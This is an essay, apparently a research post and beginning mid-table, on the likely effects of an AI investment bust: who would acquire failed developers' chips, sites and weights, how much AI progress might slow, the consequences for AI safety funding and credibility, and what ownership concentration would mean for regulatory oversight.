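| Model weights | The developers, or anyone at all if the weights are public | The private models of a failed developer |
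| Power | Utilities, data center owners and companies with long-term contracts, such as Microsoft and Google | Sites that already have a grid connection |

Losses could spread between these groups. Transformer describes how interlinked debts among AI companies could turn one failure into several. If Anthropic couldn't pay for the computing it has promised to rent from Nscale and Lambda, for example, those two companies' lenders would suffer too.

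### The hyperscalers as buyers

Most analysts who discuss ownership expect the richest technology companies to come out ahead. Nesov thought a survivor such as Google could choose among the failed developers' researchers and nearly finished sites. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a commenter pointed out that Google, Microsoft and Amazon could also use idle chips for their AI projects if cloud customers stopped renting them. Transformer suggested that a company with enough money and conviction could buy compute for "cents on the dollar" and even speed up its research.

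Conviction matters because shareholders might object to buying AI companies during an AI crash. Mark Zuckerberg could overrule them because he controls Meta through its share structure, but executives elsewhere would find that harder.

A whole company might still be too expensive to buy. In early November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 66% chance that Anthropic would be worth $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion when it listed. Even after a 90% fall from that range, it would be worth at least $150 billion, more than twice the four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow of $62 billion in the year to September. The hyperscalers could pay with their own shares, but those would probably have fallen too. Hiring the researchers and taking over the leases would cost much less.

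Investors aren't sure that the hyperscalers would be safe. When Bank of America asked fund managers where a credit crisis was most likely to begin, 38% chose hyperscalers' bonds and 30% chose private credit, HedgeCo Insights reports. This seems to conflict with Morgan Stanley's estimate that the most creditworthy hyperscalers hold more cash than debt, but investors may be looking ahead to 2027, when spending could far exceed the companies' own cash flow.

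Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, doesn't think newcomers could use cheap chips after a bust the way Google and others used cheap fiber. In *When it all comes crashing down*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he argues that "three-year-old chips at firesale prices" won't help anyone challenge companies that can afford the latest hardware.

Running costs don't fully support Kshirsagar's argument. In the earlier one-gigawatt example, operating costs are about 12% of the full cost of new computing. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, three-year-old chips need about 2.7 times as much power for the same work. Someone who got the old site for nothing could therefore do that work for about a third of what it costs on new chips. This advantage would last only until the chips wear out, and the hyperscalers could outbid newcomers for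 such sites. Kshirsagar is probably right about who would win, though more because the hyperscalers have money than because the chips are old.

### Utilities, infrastructure funds and electricity customers

Buildings and power connections suit a different kind of buyer. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) expects a crash like the telecom bust, with huge losses for investors and cheap assets for utilities and infrastructure funds. Those buyers could then supply power for the next phase of growth.

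Infrastructure funds want steady income for decades, which is much easier to get when they buy at low prices. Suppose the buildings and power equipment at a site cost $17.5 billion, and after a crash they bring in $600 million a year in rent, net of expenses. The original owner earns 3.4% a year on its investment, while a fund that buys the same assets for $5 billion earns 12%. The tenant brings its own chips, so the fund doesn't bear the risk of them becoming obsolete.

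Utilities are in a more difficult position because they are spending heavily on the boom themselves. They plan to invest $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure from 2025 to 2030, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told the Bulletin that much of the local equipment built for data centers would probably be unnecessary if the data centers closed. Long-distance transmission lines would still be useful, and power plants might find other customers.

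Peskoe expects some utilities to ask regulators to let them recover the cost from everyone who buys electricity. Households could then pay for a data center's power supply without owning any of it. Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special rates for large customers. Some regulators are also working on exit fees for data centers that close before their contracts end, but these fees help only if the company can still pay them.

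### Governments

Governments have rescued technology networks before. A company owned by Singapore's government bought most of Global Crossing, and an American defense contract kept Iridium's satellites in orbit. A government could similarly rescue an AI developer by taking a stake in it or promising to buy its services.

A rescue of the financial system seems more likely than a rescue of any particular AI company. Odlyzko told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the Federal Reserve would probably put huge amounts of cash into the financial system, as it did after 2008. He expects this to help the wealthy most, since they own most of the shares that would recover, and to make politics more polarized. Gita Gopinath, former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned that a crash as large as the dot-com crash could wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household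 wealth. She thought record government debt and political pressure on the Federal Reserve had left the United States less able to respond.

The cost of a narrower rescue would depend on what the government wanted to protect. A modest government contract might be enough to keep a neocloud's machines running, because bankruptcy can separate the machines from most of the debt. Repaying the lenders in full would cost far more without helping AI any further.

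### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can run the models. These open-weight models would remain available if the company that made them went bankrupt. A bust could make them cheaper to run by lowering chip rents, much as cheap fiber lowered costs for internet companies.

They would be a close substitute for private models, because the best of them are only months behind the best private ones.

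A gap this small would reduce what creditors could get for a failed developer's weights. Global Crossing did not have a new owner until the year after it filed for bankruptcy. If selling an AI developer took that long, models that anyone could download might have caught up with its best one by then.

It is less clear that the developers of open-weight models would gain. They can leave most of the cost of serving users to other companies, but they still have to pay for training, and giving away the weights makes that cost harder to recover. A developer short of cash might stop releasing its weights, especially a start-up that depends on investors.

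A bust could widen or narrow the gap between open-weight models and the leading ones. Suppose the best open-weight model is three months behind. At the old growth rate of 3.55-fold a year, a developer's compute grows 37% in three months. If everyone's compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, the same growth would take about 11 months, so open models would appear much further behind even though they were no worse relative to the leaders. But if open-model developers mostly copy methods that the leaders have already tested, they could catch up while the leaders slowed down.

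Chinese developers might also face a milder bust. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China is less exposed because its investment focuses on using AI in factories, logistics and public services. A crash in American finance could therefore leave more of the world using Chinese models, even if American companies still owned most of the chips.

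### Would progress slow much?

The clearest disagreement about speed is in the comments on a post by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A reader argued that a bust would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. The reader reasoned that AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and research, which depends on exponential growth in money and in people joining the field, and that a bust would interrupt both. By contrast, the reader said, less money would hardly have slowed the iPhone, because Apple had more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and no good way to invest it.

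Todd agreed that a deep and lasting cut in compute spending would slow AI a lot, but he doubted that a crash in share prices would necessarily cause one. Hyperscalers' revenues don't usually rise and fall with the economy. Past investment had already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and new advances might have attracted more money by then. This persuaded the reader that a spiral of lower investment and weaker AI was less likely.

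Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is also optimistic about the technology. He argues in *Bubble Politics* that the biggest developers would survive a crash because many of their researchers are "missionaries not mercenaries" and most of the money for the next few years of data centers is already committed. He thinks the compute needed to build AI with human-level general ability may already be on the way. Transformer concludes that a crash would probably delay such AI, and notes that almost no published timelines account for that possibility.

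Much of this disagreement is about how long a cut would last. Judging by the hyperscalers' accounts, the answer probably lies between the two positions. In the year to September 2026, the hyperscalers paid for all their capital spending from their own cash flow, with some left over. If their profits held up, they could keep spending at about that level without borrowing, but they could not keep increasing it by 70% a year. Their profits might fall, though, because some of their cloud revenue comes from AI developers that spend investors' money.

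Much of the expert opinion also predates this situation. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash*, guessed that a 50% fall in AI shares might lengthen his AI timelines by "a couple of years". None of the other experts comes as close to giving an estimate. He has since acknowledged that borrowing funds much more of the investment than it did when he wrote the post. Leicht wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and Transformer and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published their articles later that year. Nandlall published his in November 2026.

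Some of the experts also have interests at stake. Todd had about half of his share investments in AI companies when he wrote, and Nandlall runs a consulting business. These interests don't make them wrong, and Todd was arguing that his own shares might crash.

Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022, yet ChatGPT came out that November, which is one piece of evidence that a fall in share prices need not hold AI back. But AI spending soon soared, so 2022 can't show what would happen if budgets fell too.

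### Money and credibility in AI safety

A bust could hurt people who work on AI safety even if it hardly slowed AI down. Todd noted that many of their donors have wealth tied to AI shares. He believed that Good Ventures, a foundation that funds AI safety work, still had investments in Meta, and that other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall too, so donors' wealth might halve.

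Anthropic's growth has increased the amount at risk. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, a donor who owns 0.1% of it has $1.5 billion, and a 50% fall in its value would remove $750 million of possible donations.

Some donors hold AI shares as part of a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares should rise when safety work needs more money. If AI slows down, donors lose money but have more time. The strategy works badly if share prices crash while AI keeps advancing, which Leicht thinks could happen.

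Commenters on Todd's post objected to these investments for other reasons. One compared them to climate donors' investing in oil companies, and thought they would bias people against stopping AI development. Todd shared some of this concern but thought selling would be very costly, because if AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to more than half, their shares would do about ten times as well as the overall market. Another commenter suggested that someone very pessimistic about fast AI progress might prefer the opposite hedge, investments that rise when AI shares fall, because the money could do the most good during a slowdown.

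Safety advocates could also lose credibility. Todd expected the public to see them as alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, and thought new policies would be harder to pass for some years. Leicht argues that this could happen even if their technical predictions were correct, because AI policy experts built their reputations by saying that AI would matter more than governments expected, and politicians would take a crash as proof that they had exaggerated. Support would fall for building data centers and for proposals to prevent catastrophes, which rely on politicians believing that AI will become very powerful. Populists would find it easier to dismiss expert advice altogether.

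Leicht advises people who predicted technical progress to keep quiet for a while after a crash, because explaining that they hadn't been predicting share prices would only remind others of the hype. He may underestimate the risk of silence, since other people would write the new rules in the meantime.

He also expected political doubts to hurt AI investment, because the industry needs permits, government customers and favorable rules. There is some support for this, as John reports that technology shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 partly because investors worried that spending on data centers would slow after the American midterm elections.

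Others see a crash as an opportunity. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* criticizes AI safety researchers and funders for working with the big developers, and proposes funding a separate movement that would be ready to act. Companies with less money would have less to spend on lobbying, and voters who had lost savings might want stricter rules. Margaret O'Mara told Transformer that the Great Depression led to lasting "regulatory guardrails". Those rules dealt largely with finance, however, and a crash in AI shares could just as easily lead to new limits on lending rather than on AI models.

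### Fewer owners

If the hyperscalers absorbed their weaker competitors, regulators would have fewer companies to inspect, and the survivors might find it easier to agree on safety standards. They might also feel less pressure to release a model before testing it properly. But each survivor would be more powerful, and a government that relied on two or three of them for computing would find it hard to punish one. With fewer developers, fewer outside experts could check a company's claims about its own models. A government that had bought shares in a developer would have a financial reason to go easy on it.

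A company with its own cash and chips might not need to sell its best models. Leicht argues that policy already focuses too much on products, when some of the largest risks come from models that developers use internally. A hyperscaler that bought a failing developer could keep its strongest model for its own research, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover that model.

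Open-weight models would limit this concentration of power, but they make oversight harder in another way, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. After a bust, a few companies could own most of the chips while thousands of others ran models only slightly less capable. Inspecting the largest data centers would then cover most frontier training, but much less of how people use AI.
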